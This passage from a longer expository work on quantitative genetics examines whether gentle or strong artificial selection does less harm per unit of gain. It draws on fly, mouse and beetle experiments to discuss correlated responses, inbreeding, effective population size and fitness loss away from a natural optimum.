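Under the formula, gentle and strong selection should do equal harm for equal gain, but its predictions of how much harm are often poor. It fits some experiments well. Bohren and colleagues cite fruit flies selected for wing length or thorax length, in which the genetic correlation estimated at the start matched the one revealed by selection. In another fly experiment, selection for more and for fewer bristles on the abdomen should, by the formula, have caused equal and opposite changes in the number on the thorax. Selection for more abdominal bristles did increase the number on the thorax, but selection for fewer had no such side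 effect.

In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (1960), Falconer selected some mice for growth on a rich diet and others for growth on a poor one. In each generation he reared some mice from each line on the other diet, which gave two estimates of the genetic correlation between growth on the two diets. Over the first four generations the estimates agreed, at 0.67 and 0.65. Over generations 5 to 13 they were 1.25 and −0.02. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so by then the formula used to calculate the estimates no longer described what was happening.

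Bohren and colleagues argue that such results should be expected and that a symmetrical response would be more surprising. They modelled two traits controlled by four genes. One gene affected only the first trait, one affected only the second, one raised both, and one raised the first but lowered the second. They used a computer to track the allele frequencies over nine generations, usually with about 40% of animals kept as parents.

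In one run, the alleles that raised trait 1 started at a frequency of 20% in both shared genes. Their effects on trait 2 cancelled exactly, so the genetic correlation was zero. Selection for trait 1 made both alleles more common at the same pace, and trait 2 never changed. When selection was for trait 2 instead, trait 1 rose by 0.77 standard deviations. The allele that raised both traits started at 20% and could become much more common. In the other gene, the allele that raised trait 2 and lowered trait 1 started at 80%, so it soon could increase little further. The effects on trait 1 therefore stopped cancelling.

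This kind of cancellation makes a genetic correlation much less stable than a heritability. Every gene that affects a trait adds to its genetic variance, but shared genes can add to the covariance or subtract from it. Suppose one group of genes contributes +10 to the covariance and another −13, for a total of −3. If the second contribution shrinks by a fifth, the total becomes −0.4, a loss of nearly nine tenths. If the same groups contribute 10 and 13 to the target's variance, the same shrinkage lowers the variance from 23 to 20.4, a loss of only about a tenth. In Parker's simulations, every shared gene pushed both traits in the same direction, so the genes' contributions to the covariance could not cancel, which may be why theory worked so well there.

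A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that two traits are nearly independent. Gregory Carey showed in *Inference About Genetic Correlations* (1988) that two traits can share all their genes and still have a low genetic correlation, or share only a few and have a high one. When a breeder measures a correlation near zero, the traits may still share genes with large effects that happen to cancel out in the current herd.

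Gromko, Briot and colleagues (1991), in *Selection on Copulation Duration in Drosophila melanogaster*, also found that selecting fruit flies for how long they mate produced a predictable direct response but unpredictable correlated responses. Lascoux (1997), in *Unpredictability of Correlated Response to Selection*, added gene linkage and initial allele frequencies to the causes of this unpredictability. Chance is another cause, because in a small population some alleles become common or disappear by accident, and even a modest change of this kind can upset a balance between genes with opposing effects.

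### Six repeats of the same experiment

To find out how much luck matters, Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, split a strain of mice into six replicates and ran the same experiment in each. Each replicate had one line selected for high weight at six weeks, one selected for low weight and one unselected control. Every line had eight breeding pairs per generation, or sometimes fewer because of infertility. After 23 generations, the large mice weighed on average about 45% more than the controls, and the small mice about 38% less.

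Even the direct response varied a great deal between replicates. Over the first ten generations, the heritability calculated from the results ranged from 21% to 43%. Falconer attributed most of the variation to random drift and warned that a single experiment of this size could be very misleading after five or even ten generations.

The side effects fitted the formula only at first. Heavier female mice tend to have larger litters, so litter size should have risen in the large lines and fallen in the small ones. It did so for about five generations, then declined in all three groups, fastest in the small lines. The share of matings that produced young fell equally in the large and small lines, much further than in the controls. By the end, each mating produced on average 7.4 weaned young in the controls, 6.6 in the large lines and 4.4 in the small lines.

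A constant genetic correlation cannot explain why selection for either large or small size does harm, because if selection for large mice lowers fertility, selection for small mice should raise it. Falconer suggested that selection had left the mice with two identical copies of more of their genes, as inbreeding does. Because i does not cancel for this part of the harm, only experiments can show whether gentler selection would have reduced it.

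Some natural selection also opposed the breeder's selection. In the last eight generations of one large line, replicate F, infertile pairs were 1.73 grams heavier than fertile ones. Their failure to breed cut the selection achieved to 63% of what it would have been if every pair had been fertile. In the other large lines, natural selection had little effect on weight. In four of the six small lines, the lighter pairs were more often infertile instead.

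The large lines all seemed to be approaching the same maximum weight but differed in fertility and litter size. Falconer thought that different genetic changes might have led to roughly the same final size. *How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation* describes a more recent fruit fly experiment that fits this idea. Researchers selected five nearly identical populations for resistance to drying out. After 13 generations the populations did not differ significantly in resistance, but a different set of genetic variants had responded in each. If those variants have different side effects, two populations can make the same gain with different amounts of harm.

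Falconer gave his large line D and line F the same treatment, but between generations 11 and 23, 6% of pairs in line D left no surviving offspring, compared with 31% in line F. Line F had undergone less selection in total, partly because many of its heaviest mice failed to breed. If Falconer had selected line F strongly and line D gently, the difference would have looked like powerful evidence for gentle selection.

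## Experiments that varied selection strength and the number of parents

A fair test of gentle selection needs several lines at each strength, as Falconer's lines D and F show. Frankham and colleagues' fruit fly experiment had 37 selected lines and 10 unselected controls. Each line had 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents in every generation, and the selected parents were the top 10, 20, 40 or 80% of the flies scored. Chance matters more in small populations, so most of the 10-pair treatments had five replicate lines. The most laborious treatment, which selected the top 10% to get 40 pairs, required scoring 400 pairs of flies per generation and had only one line.

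### Twelve generations of selection for bristles

The table shows roughly how many bristles each treatment gained in 12 generations, averaged over males and females. Each figure is the total selection applied multiplied by the realized heritability, which is the heritability that the observed response implies.

| Pairs of parents | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 40% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
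| 20 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.9 |

Stronger selection usually gave more gain. The exception, 20 pairs at 10%, had only two lines, and one of them responded poorly.

The flies showed little sign that strong selection produced less gain per unit of selection applied, which would have raised the harm per unit of gain even if the side effects themselves followed the formula. Realized heritability, which measures gain per unit of selection, averaged 15.9% in the lines that kept 10%, 15.6% at 20% and 17.6% at 40%, and for a given number of parents it had no consistent relationship to the strength of selection. It rose more clearly with the number of parents, averaging 14.6% with 10 pairs, 16.2% with 20 and 18.3% with 40, excluding the 80% lines.

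Among the lines with 100 pairs scored per generation, realized heritability was 15.5% when the experimenters kept 10 pairs, 18.0% when they kept 20 and 20.3% when they kept 40. The more gently selected lines also had up to four times as many parents, so a breeder with a fixed budget for scoring could easily draw the wrong conclusion that gentler selection itself is more efficient.

The lines that kept 80% hardly responded. The formula predicted a gain of about one bristle over the 12 generations, but the average gain was smaller. The unselected controls rose by about one bristle in the first five generations, most likely because conditions early in the experiment had held bristle numbers down. Realized heritability in the ten 80% lines ranged from −3% to 46%, and in eight of them it did not differ significantly from zero. Frankham and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about such weak selection,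 except that it was unlikely to be very effective. They note that Clayton, Morris and Robertson had the same difficulty with flies in 1957.

These lines provide little evidence about whether mild selection is safe. The noise could hide a gain of one bristle, so it could also hide a side effect of similar size. An experiment on this scale therefore could not have shown that keeping 80% was harmless.

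Frankham and colleagues counted bristles but not offspring, so their evidence of harm is only indirect. They took flies from the selected lines at generations 5 and 10 and let them breed without further artificial selection. In about half of the lines, bristle number fell by one to two within five generations. Natural selection may have been favouring flies with fewer bristles, which would mean that extra bristles, or the genes behind them, had reduced the flies' fitness. But selection can also build up favourable combinations of genes that break up once it stops, and the experimenters could not distinguish between the two explanations.

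### How far selection can go in the long run

Using few parents also limits how far a population can eventually move, because useful alleles disappear by chance before selection can make them common. The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out in 1960 that the strongest possible selection gives the fastest immediate gain, but breeding from half the population in each generation gives the highest eventual limit, as Frankham (1977) reports in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*.

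The reason is simple if each gene has only a small effect. The eventual gain is then proportional to the number of parents multiplied by the selection intensity. A breeder who scores T animals keeps p × T of them, and the intensity is i = z/p, where z is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. Multiplying the two gives:

(p × T) × (z/p) = T × z

The proportion selected cancels, so it affects the limit only through z. The normal curve is highest in the middle, so z is greatest when half of the animals are kept (p = 50%). It is 0.40 at that point, compared with 0.39 at 40%, 0.28 at 20% and 0.18 at 10%. Keeping 10% therefore gives up more than half of the possible gain, while keeping 40% gives up about 3%. Keeping 80% has the same limit as keeping 20%, because the curve is symmetrical, but each unit of gain takes four times as long.

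This is an argument for gentle selection even if the breeder cares only about the target trait. But it assumes that the number of animals scored is fixed and that the breeder has a great deal of time. In 1970 Robertson extended the theory to programmes that stop after a given number of generations. Frankham calculated that a fly breeder who scores 200 pairs and stops after 12 generations should keep 5%, while one who scores 50 pairs and continues for 50 generations should keep 28%.

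Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968), in the second part of *The effects of population size and selection intensity in selection*, followed the fly lines to generation 50. For a fixed number of parents, stronger selection made the response faster and its total larger. For a fixed number of flies scored, they report that the response increased as selection became weaker, but that the proportion selected mattered much less than the number scored. At generation 16 they also started sublines with fewer parents but the same strength of selection. These sublines fell behind their parent lines at once and gained much less, which is good evidence that the number of parents matters independently of selection strength.

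Frankham's later ranking of the same lines gives weaker support to gentle selection. Among the lines with 100 pairs scored, those that kept 10% were ahead at generation 12 and still ahead at generation 50. The lines that kept 40% had overtaken those that kept 20% by generation 35, but not those that kept 10%. With 200 pairs scored, the lines that kept 10% were also ahead of those that kept 20% at generation 50. Gentler selection did clearly better only with 50 pairs scored, where the lines that kept 40% had passed those that kept 20% by generation 25 and stayed ahead.

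The theory predicted the rankings well for short programmes and large numbers scored, but poorly for the rest. Chance may explain some of the failures. Much of the response also seemed to come from a few genes with large effects, some of them lethal in two copies, whereas Robertson's calculation assumes that selection does not use up the genetic variation. None of the lines kept 50% as parents, so the experiment did not directly test Robertson's best-known result.

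*Population size and selection intensity effects on short-term response* (1997) describes a four-generation experiment that selected flour beetles on an index of pupal and adult weight, with 1 to 16 pairs of parents and 20 to 50% of the beetles kept. When the number of beetles scored was equal and high, strong selection was a better choice than a large number of parents. Four generations is too short for the disadvantages of having few parents to build up.

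### Flour beetles at five strengths

*The effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egg-laying* (Ruano, Orozco and López-Fanjul, 1975) describes an earlier beetle experiment that lasted long enough for that cost to appear. The researchers selected flour beetles for the number of eggs a virgin female laid over four days. In each generation, they scored about 200 females per line, kept the best 5, 10, 20, 33 or 50%, and chose an equal number of males at random. Each treatment had two replicate lines and ran for 32 generations. The starting average was 19 eggs.

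They also used pedigrees to calculate the inbreeding coefficient, which is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene both descend from the same copy in an ancestor. If a brother and sister with unrelated parents mate, their offspring have a coefficient of 25%. The fourth column below estimates the coefficient when each treatment had gained 54 eggs, the most that the gentlest treatment achieved. The estimates assume that inbreeding built up at a steady rate and that the gain was steady within each half of the experiment.

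| Females kept | Eggs gained in 32 generations | Inbreeding after 32 generations | Estimated inbreeding at a gain of 54 eggs | Selection lost in generations 16–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86 | 57% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 84 | 36% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 88 | 23% | 12% | 23% |
| 33% | 80 | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 54 | 6% | 6% | 8% |

After 32 generations, the first four treatments did not differ significantly in egg laying, but inbreeding was five times as high in the lines that kept 5% as in those that kept 33%. The strongest selection had an advantage early on. In the first 16 generations, the 5% lines gained 65 eggs and the 33% lines gained 51. After that, one of the two 5% lines stopped responding to selection.

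At equal gain, selecting 33% instead of 5% still cuts the estimated inbreeding from 30% to 6%. Selecting 50% does not reduce it further, because the gentler programme takes so many more generations to reach the same gain.

The last column comes closer to measuring harm. Some selected beetles died or failed to reproduce, so the experimenters achieved weaker selection than they intended. In the second half of the experiment, the shortfall was 30% in the lines that kept 5%, and 8% in the lines that kept 50%. Ruano and colleagues concluded that inbreeding in the most strongly selected lines had caused natural selection to counteract the artificial selection. The shortfall is only a rough guide to fitness, because it depends on which beetles fail as well as how many.

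After generation 32, the researchers stopped selecting and left the beetles to breed in cages for seven months. The 5% and 10% lines were lost by accident. Of the three lines tested, the line in which 20% were kept lost 21 of its 86 extra eggs, the 33% line lost 5 of 78, and the 50% line lost 3 of 56, which was not a significant change. The 20% and 33% lines had gained similar numbers of eggs, so the size of the gain cannot easily explain why the 20% line lost four times as many. But each figure comes from a single line, so chance could explain the difference.

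Of the results in these experiments, the beetle results are the most favourable to gentle selection, but they cannot show that gentleness was the cause, because the gentler lines also had more mothers. The experimenters always scored about 200 females, so the lines that kept 5% had 10 mothers per generation and those that kept 50% had 100.

### Inbreeding at equal gain

The effect of parent numbers on inbreeding is well enough understood to calculate. Geneticists start from the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an ideal randomly breeding population that would become inbred at the same rate as the real one. Each generation adds inbreeding of:

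1 / (2Ne)

This fraction applies to whatever part of the population's genes is not yet inbred, so after t generations the inbreeding coefficient is:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))ᵗ

In a selected population, the effective population size (Ne) is usually smaller than the number of parents. The best animals tend to be related, so one good family may supply several parents while another supplies none. Jones examined this in three fly lines that each had 10 pairs of parents, with 20% of flies selected to breed. Ne was generally lowest when the lines were responding fastest, and in some generations only a few families supplied much of the genetic variation found five generations later.

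Stronger selection reduces the effective population size relative to the actual number of parents. Frankham gives the expected ratio of the two as about 0.45 when the breeder keeps 10%, 0.65 at 20% and 0.79 at 40%. He considered this the most likely reason why the fly lines that kept 40% had done better than predicted over the long run, though it doesn't explain why the 10% lines did well.

Suppose a breeder scores 100 pairs per generation and wants the gain that ten generations at p = 10% would produce. If the response follows the formula, the results are:

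| Proportion selected (p) | Parents | Effective size | Inbreeding added per generation | Generations needed | Inbreeding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 9 | 5.6% | 10 | 44% |
| 20% | 40 | 26 | 1.9% | 12.5 | 22% |
| 40% | 80 | 63 | 0.8% | 18.2 | 13% |

Unlike the correlated response, inbreeding for a given gain depends on selection intensity. The programme that keeps 10% reaches the same gain as the one that keeps 40% but ends with more than three times the inbreeding. Most of the difference comes from having 20 parents instead of 80, and part comes from the lower ratio of effective to actual population size.

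The comparison changes if the breeder always keeps 20 parents. Keeping 10% then means scoring 200 animals, and keeping 40% means scoring 50. Keeping 40% adds less inbreeding per generation, 3.2% instead of 5.6%, but still takes 18 generations instead of 10. Both programmes end with inbreeding of about 44%, while keeping 20% ends with 39%. So with the number of parents fixed, gentler selection does not consistently reduce inbreeding for the same gain.

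The next table repeats this calculation with the gains observed in the fly experiment. It divides the inbreeding expected after 12 generations, using Frankham's ratios, by the number of bristles gained, in percentage points of inbreeding per bristle.

| Pairs of parents | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With 10 pairs of parents, inbreeding per bristle was highest under the gentlest selection, and with 40 pairs it was almost the same at every strength. The number of parents made a far larger difference. At each strength, going from 10 pairs to 40 reduced inbreeding per bristle by at least three quarters. In the three treatments with 100 pairs scored, it was 8.3 with 10 pairs at 10%, 3.8 with 20 pairs at 20%, and 2.2 with 40 pairs at 40%. Almost all of that improvement came from the extra parents, but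 someone who saw only those three treatments would credit it to gentle selection.

Frankham's ratios are expected values, and a breeder can exceed them. In the beetle lines that kept 5%, the recorded inbreeding corresponds to an effective size of about 19 from 20 parents. Ruano and colleagues scored the same number of daughters from every family and selected only among females, and both choices would have kept the ratio high.

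The damage from inbreeding depends on the species and the measure of fitness. Latter and Robertson (1962), in *The effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness*, used a competitive index, which measures how many offspring the flies leave when they compete with a standard strain. One generation of brother–sister mating halved the index. If every further 25 percentage points of inbreeding halved it again, the breeder in the example who kept 10% of 100 pairs would end with flies at about 30% of their original fitness, and the breeder who kept 40% would end with flies at about 69%.

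These percentages are probably too pessimistic for both breeders. Brother–sister mating produces inbreeding very quickly, while a slower programme gives natural selection time to remove some of the harmful alleles. The competitive index is also a demanding test, and farm animals rarely compete with a rival strain for food. Even if each 25 points removed only a tenth of fitness, the breeders would still differ considerably, ending with about 83% and 95%.

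### More parents instead of weaker selection

If the breeder who keeps 10% scores 390 pairs instead of 100, 39 pairs become parents, and inbreeding after ten generations is about 13%, the same as for the breeder who keeps 40% of 100 pairs. The breeder who keeps 10% still reaches the desired gain in ten generations instead of 18.

The faster programme requires scoring 3,900 pairs in total, roughly twice as many as the slower one, which requires about 1,820. If measuring is expensive and the breeder has plenty of time, gentler selection may be the better way to limit inbreeding. Breeders can also slow inbreeding by managing how closely the parents are related, which does not require scoring more animals.

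*Large Genetic Change at Small Fitness Cost in Large Populations* describes an experiment that combined very strong selection with a very large number of parents. The experimenters selected two populations of fruit flies for speed in a wind tunnel, keeping on average the fastest 4.5%, a selection intensity of about 2.1. The estimated effective population size was between 500 and 1,000, which at that selection strength requires scoring roughly 11,000 or more flies per generation. The flies' average apparent speed rose from about 2 centimetres per second to 170 and was still rising slowly after 100 generations.

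When tested at generations 50 and 85, the flies had lost little or no competitive fitness compared with the controls. At these effective population sizes, inbreeding would have reached only 4 to 8% by generation 85, so the result agrees with the calculations above. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that strong selection is harmful in itself, since selection here was stronger than any in the bristle experiment and went on for much longer.

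There are two reasons for caution. A fly must be generally healthy to fly well, so selection for speed may have worked against many harmful alleles, which selection for bristles or body fat would not do. The experiment also had no gently selected populations, so it cannot rule out that gentler selection would have done slightly better.

### Mice that lost fitness in large populations

Side effects were worse in mice selected for growth. Ruano and colleagues mention work by Hanrahan, Eisen and Legates, who selected mice for weight gain after weaning. The lines had between 1 and 16 pairs of parents, and the experimenters kept 25% or 50% of the mice or did not select at all. Over 14 generations, they also recorded body weights, litter size, litter weight at 12 days, infertile matings and two indexes of reproductive performance.

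Most of the side effects followed the formula. Body weights and litter size increased more under stronger selection and in larger populations. Both rose in the lines with 16 pairs, as expected from the positive genetic correlation between growth and litter size. In the lines with one or two pairs, several of these traits fell instead.

Traits connected with fitness, by contrast, tended to decline most in the smallest and the largest populations at each strength of selection. The researchers attributed the decline in the smallest populations to inbreeding depression. This is to be expected, because with one pair of parents, every mating after the first generation is between a brother and a sister.

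Inbreeding is a poor explanation for the lost fitness in the largest populations, which were the least inbred. The researchers suggested that selection had moved these mice too far from the body weight, and perhaps the percentage of body fat, at which they reproduced best. The 16-pair lines had responded most to selection, so they would have moved furthest. The researchers proposed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and ranking populations by lost fitness does not measure how much each lost per gram of extra growth.

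Using more parents would not prevent this kind of harm, because it would preserve useful alleles and so help the mice become even heavier. Gentler selection would only delay the loss.

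## Distance from the natural optimum

The suggestion that these mice had moved too far from the weight at which they bred best draws on an old idea in genetics, that for many traits an intermediate value suits an animal better than either extreme. Geneticists call this best value the optimum, and they call natural selection for animals near it stabilizing selection. A population that has bred undisturbed for a long time should be near its optimum, and selective breeding then moves it away. In several of Falconer's mouse lines, the infertile pairs were more extreme in size than the fertile ones.

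### Why harm can grow faster than gain

Nicholas (1974), in *Studies on artificial and natural selection*, a doctoral thesis, describes the usual model. If a population's mean lies d standard deviations from the optimum, its reproductive fitness, as a share of what it would be at the optimum, is:

w = e^(−C × d² / 2)

Here e is about 2.718, and C measures how strongly natural selection acts on the trait, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (only animals exactly at the optimum reproduce). While the loss is small, it is close to C × d²/2, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the harm. The fruit flies described below suggest a C of about 0.1 for the number of bristles on the abdomen, which gives:

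| Distance from the optimum | Fitness lost | Fitness lost per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 standard deviations | 18% | 9 points |
| 4 standard deviations | 55% | 14 points |

A breeder who saw a 5% loss after the first standard deviation and assumed a straight line would expect to lose 20% after four.

Selection intensity does not appear in the formula. If heritability is 0.4 and natural selection does not interfere, a breeder who keeps 10% of the animals moves the population two standard deviations in about three generations. A breeder who keeps half takes about six, and the population loses the same 18%. After another six generations at that gentler pace, the population has moved four standard deviations and lost 55%. A per-generation limit therefore only postpones the harm. A total limit of two standard deviations holds the loss at 18%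 however long the programme runs. Stopping at two standard deviations instead of four gives up half of the gain and avoids two thirds of the harm.

The same curve can arise without any optimum for the trait itself. Some genes may work best when an animal inherits two different versions. Selection for an extreme trait makes the two copies identical more often, so extreme animals would then be less fit even if their size or bristle count does no harm. The researchers who selected the mice argued in 1973 that their results favoured a true optimum, but Nicholas objected that this gene effect could have produced exactly the same results.

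The second explanation also makes it risky to predict future harm by looking at the founders. Alan Robertson showed in 1956 that, under this model, a population selected until its average reaches a given score is less fit than unselected animals with that score. An unselected animal's extreme score is usually due partly to its environment, so it has fewer of the genes responsible than a selected animal with the same score. A breeder could find that the heaviest founders are healthy and still end up with an unhealthy herd of the same weight.

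### When natural selection stops the breeder

If the optimum is real, natural selection pulls the population back in every generation, and it pulls harder as the distance grows. This leads to an argument for gentle selection that J. W. James worked out in 1962 and that Nicholas developed, later publishing on the same conflict with Robertson in 1980. In standard deviations, the population moves each generation by:

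h² × (i − C × d)

The breeder contributes the first term in the brackets and natural selection the second. Progress stops when they are equal, at a distance of i/C. Weaker selection therefore stalls closer to the optimum. With C at 0.1, the results are:

| Proportion selected (p) | Distance at which progress stops | Fitness remaining there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.6 standard deviations | under 0.01% |
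| 20% | 14.0 | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 4% |
| 80% | 3.5 | 54% |

The argument is correct, but the protection is much weaker than it seems. A population under strong selection would die out long before it stalled. Even keeping half of the animals would destroy nearly all of their fitness. Only very mild selection, which keeps 80% of them, stalls while the population is still in tolerable condition.

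For the same gain, weak selection does as much harm as strong selection in this model. To move the population three standard deviations with a heritability of 0.4, a breeder needs about 5 generations when keeping 10% of the population, 12 when keeping 50% and 48 when keeping 80%. The population loses 36% of its fitness in each case. The breeder who keeps 10% could stop selecting that strongly after reaching this point and hold the population there with a selection intensity of 0.3, which means keeping slightly more than 80%. In the earlier calculation for fertility, slower selection reduced the harm because natural selection could improve fertility through genes that had no effect on the target trait. Here all of the harm comes from the trait's value, so natural selection can only reduce it by undoing the gain.

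Very mild selection does have one practical advantage over a total limit, which is that it stops by itself. Someone has to choose where to set a total limit, usually without knowing where the optimum is or the value of C.

The strength of selection matters more if the harm comes from genes for which animals are fittest with two different versions. Suppose animals with two copies of one version score 0.2 standard deviations higher than animals with two copies of the other. Under Nicholas's condition for large populations, a breeder who keeps 10% will spread the higher-scoring version to every animal unless having two copies of it lowers fitness by more than 15%. The threshold is 7% for a breeder who keeps 50%, and 3% for one who keeps 80%. If two copies lower fitness by 10%, every animal ends up with the harm under the strongest selection, while natural selection stops the version's spread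 under the gentler programmes. The population can still gain from other genes, so gentler selection could achieve the same gain with less harm.

Real populations sometimes stop responding to selection. When Lerner and Dempster selected poultry for long shanks, progress eventually stopped, partly because eggs from long-shanked hens hatched less often. In the Virginia chicken lines, which breeders have selected for high and low body weight, the low line has responded little since generation 30. *Phenotypic evolution from genetic polymorphisms in a radial network architecture* describes this as a balance between natural and artificial selection.

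Predicting where a population will stall is much harder. James's formula strictly applies only if the genes sit so close together that recombination never separates them. Otherwise each gene reaches its balance at a different time, and progress may stop earlier than the formula predicts. In 1965, James compared his predictions with published experiments and found that the populations had approached their limits much faster than he expected, though they may simply have run out of useful genetic variation.

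A breeder should not rely on stalled progress to warn of falling fitness either. Nicholas points out that the genes that do most to lower fitness may be ones that natural selection opposes slightly too weakly to keep from spreading. A line could then come close to extinction while still responding to artificial selection. If progress stops, a breeder with enough surplus offspring can usually restart it by selecting harder.

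### Fitness in flies selected for three traits

Latter and Robertson measured fitness directly to test how it changes with selection. For *The effects of inbreeding and artificial selection on reproductive fitness*, they selected fruit flies for bristles on the abdomen, bristles on the side of the thorax, and wing length. For each trait, they selected two lines upward and two downward, with 10 pairs of parents per line in each generation. They kept 20% of the flies in the abdominal bristle and wing lines, and 40% in the thorax bristle lines.

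The experimenters measured the competitive index by putting 25 males and 25 females from a line into a bottle with equal numbers from a standard mutant strain. The flies mated and laid eggs for five days, and the experimenters then counted the offspring of each type. Flies from the founding population left 3.93 offspring for every one left by the standard strain. The index reflects male mating success, egg number and larval survival, but not lifespan, because only eggs laid in roughly the first two days produced adults in time for the count.

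Unselected control lines, also with 10 pairs of parents, show how much of the decline came from inbreeding. Their average index fell to 3.50 at generation 5, 3.14 at generation 10 and 2.39 at generation 25. Selected lines become inbred faster than unselected ones, here by an estimated 10 to 20%, so comparing them with the controls removes most but not all of the effect of inbreeding.

The abdominal bristle lines lost 28% of their fitness beyond what the controls lost after 5 generations, 57% after 10 and 76% after 20. These averages are based on the proportions of offspring used to calculate each index. Averaging the indexes directly gives 28%, 47% and 63%. Both methods count one line as having zero fitness at generation 20 because it had become sterile.

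On average the decline fitted the quadratic rule well. Between generations 5 and 10, the ratio of lost fitness (on a logarithmic scale) to the square of the distance hardly changed. The individual lines were much less regular:

| Line | Change by generation 5 | Fitness lost relative to controls | Change by generation 10 | Fitness lost relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upward | 9.5 bristles | 25% | 13.4 bristles | 58% |
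| Second upward | 6.5 | 17% | 15.9 | none |
| First downward | 9.2 | 40% | 12.5 | 83% |
| Second downward | 8.3 | 29% | 11.7 | 48% |

In three of the lines, the harm per bristle increased, as the model predicts. But the line that had moved furthest by generation 10 was as fit as the controls. By generation 20 it had moved about six standard deviations. The formula with C at 0.1 predicts an 83% loss at that distance, but the line's index was only about 22% below the controls' estimated value, and that difference could be due to chance.

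For this line's first three generations, natural selection had strongly opposed the increase in bristles, and bristle number fell back quickly when the experimenters let some of the flies breed without artificial selection. Then the opposition disappeared. Latter and Robertson inferred that a harmful stretch of chromosome had hitchhiked with genes for extra bristles, and that the line had lost it by about generation 4. Most of the later increase in bristles therefore harmed the flies very little.

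The wing-length lines behaved differently. At generation 5, three of the four were at least as fit as the controls, while one short-winged line was about 61% less fit. At generation 10, the long-winged lines were about half as fit as the controls and the short-winged lines about a tenth as fit. On average, harm grew faster than the square of the distance, although inbreeding in the later generations may explain part of this. A breeder with only one of the three healthy lines would have concluded at generation 5 that the selection was nearly harmless.

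### Trait and direction compared with intensity

Ten generations at p = 20% give a total selection intensity of 14.0, and fifteen generations at p = 40% give 14.5. The next table therefore compares the three traits after nearly the same total selection. It shows each line's fitness as a percentage of the controls'.

| Trait | Proportion selected (p) | Generation | Upward lines | Downward lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
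| Abdominal bristles | 20% | 10 | 42%, 103% | 17%, 52% |
| Wing length | 20% | 10 | 46%, 60% | 12%, 9% |
| Thorax bristles | 40% | 15 | 108%, 108% | 56%, 64% |

The most gently selected lines fared best, but the experimenters never selected any trait at both strengths. The better results could just as well be due to the trait, since genes for bristles on the thorax may have milder side effects. Among the lines selected at 20%, fitness ranged from 9% to 103% of the controls', so something other than intensity made a large difference.

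For all three traits, downward selection did more harm than upward selection. The upward thorax lines had moved more than five standard deviations without any measurable loss of fitness beyond the controls', and ten generations later they were only 12% less fit than the controls, a difference that chance could explain. The downward lines had moved less than three standard deviations and had lost about 40%. Founders that started below their optimum could explain this asymmetry, since an upward move would at first have been harmless or even beneficial, but they cannot explain why two lines selected upward for abdominal bristles, under identical treatment, ended up at 42% and 103%.

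Results from other populations also vary with the trait. Hetzer and Miller selected pigs for back-fat thickness for 13 generations and found no consistent change in fitness. *Fitness variation in response to artificial selection for reduced cell area* (Trotta, Calboli and colleagues, 2007) reports selecting fruit flies from four natural populations for smaller wings or for fewer or smaller wing cells, with no matching change in survival or development time. These flies seem to have fared far better than the short-winged lines of 1962, but survival and development time don't include mating success or the number of eggs, which could account for much of the damage.

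In these experiments, then, trait and direction predicted harm better than intensity did, and chance differences between replicate lines were also large.

### Larger populations and longer distances

These lines had only 10 pairs of parents, so some of the damage could still come from chance and inbreeding. Latter (1966), in *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila*, used larger populations and selected for the number of bristles on a small plate at the back of the thorax, where a female normally has four. In each of the first 20 generations of the main line, Latter chose 50 mothers from about 500 females scored, and 50 fathers at random, one from each family. After that, the line averaged about 27 pairs of parents.

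An earlier line with about 20 pairs of parents had lost 46% of its fitness relative to a control line after 10 generations. In the main line, 20% of pairs were effectively sterile by generation 33, compared with 3% in the founding population, and the competitive index had fallen by more than 80%. Females averaged about eight bristles by then. The flies suffered severe harm even with more than twice as many parents as in Latter and Robertson's lines.

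The number of offspring per pair fell steadily, by about 2% of the founders' number for each unit of selection applied, without the acceleration the quadratic model predicts. But each unit of selection raised the trait by 0.34 standard deviations in the first phase and by only 0.10 after females had reached about six bristles. The gain slowed because the population had less genetic variation left and because natural selection was cancelling more than half of the progress that the remaining variation should have allowed. As a result of the slower gain, the loss of offspring per standard deviation rose from about 6% to 19%, and this increase matters to a breeder deciding when to stop, whatever its cause.

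Some populations have gone much further than the quadratic rule would allow. In *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* (1980), Yoo bred six lines of flies for 86 to 89 generations, selecting 20% of the flies in each generation to form 50 pairs of parents per line. The number of abdominal bristles rose by more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations, which measure only the inherited part of the variation. Judging by the response in the first generation, that is about 18 ordinary standard deviations.

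At this distance, the formula with C = 0.1 predicts less than a ten-millionth of the original fitness, too little for a population to survive. It may describe the first few standard deviations of change, but it fails beyond some point. New mutations and rare combinations of genes may have let the flies gain bristles with less loss of fitness. Yoo's results still give little reason to think the flies lost no fitness, because most lines quickly lost much of their gain once selection stopped.

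### What happens when selection stops

A trait that reverts when selection is relaxed has probably been costly. Researchers from Norway and the United States used this reasoning to study fly wings. Small wings are normally rounder than large ones, and have been for more than 50 million years. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Searching for answers to a century-old biological question*, the researchers spent 26 generations breeding some flies in which large wings were rounder than small ones, and others in which the usual relationship was exaggerated. The normal relationship returned within 15 generations after selection stopped.

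In other lines, the researchers greatly changed the wing's shape but not the relationship between shape and size, and those wings did not change back. Laboratory flies hardly depend on good aerodynamics, so a badly shaped wing was not necessarily the problem. Geir Bolstad, the paper's lead author, thought that selection on the relationship had probably favored genes that damaged other traits.

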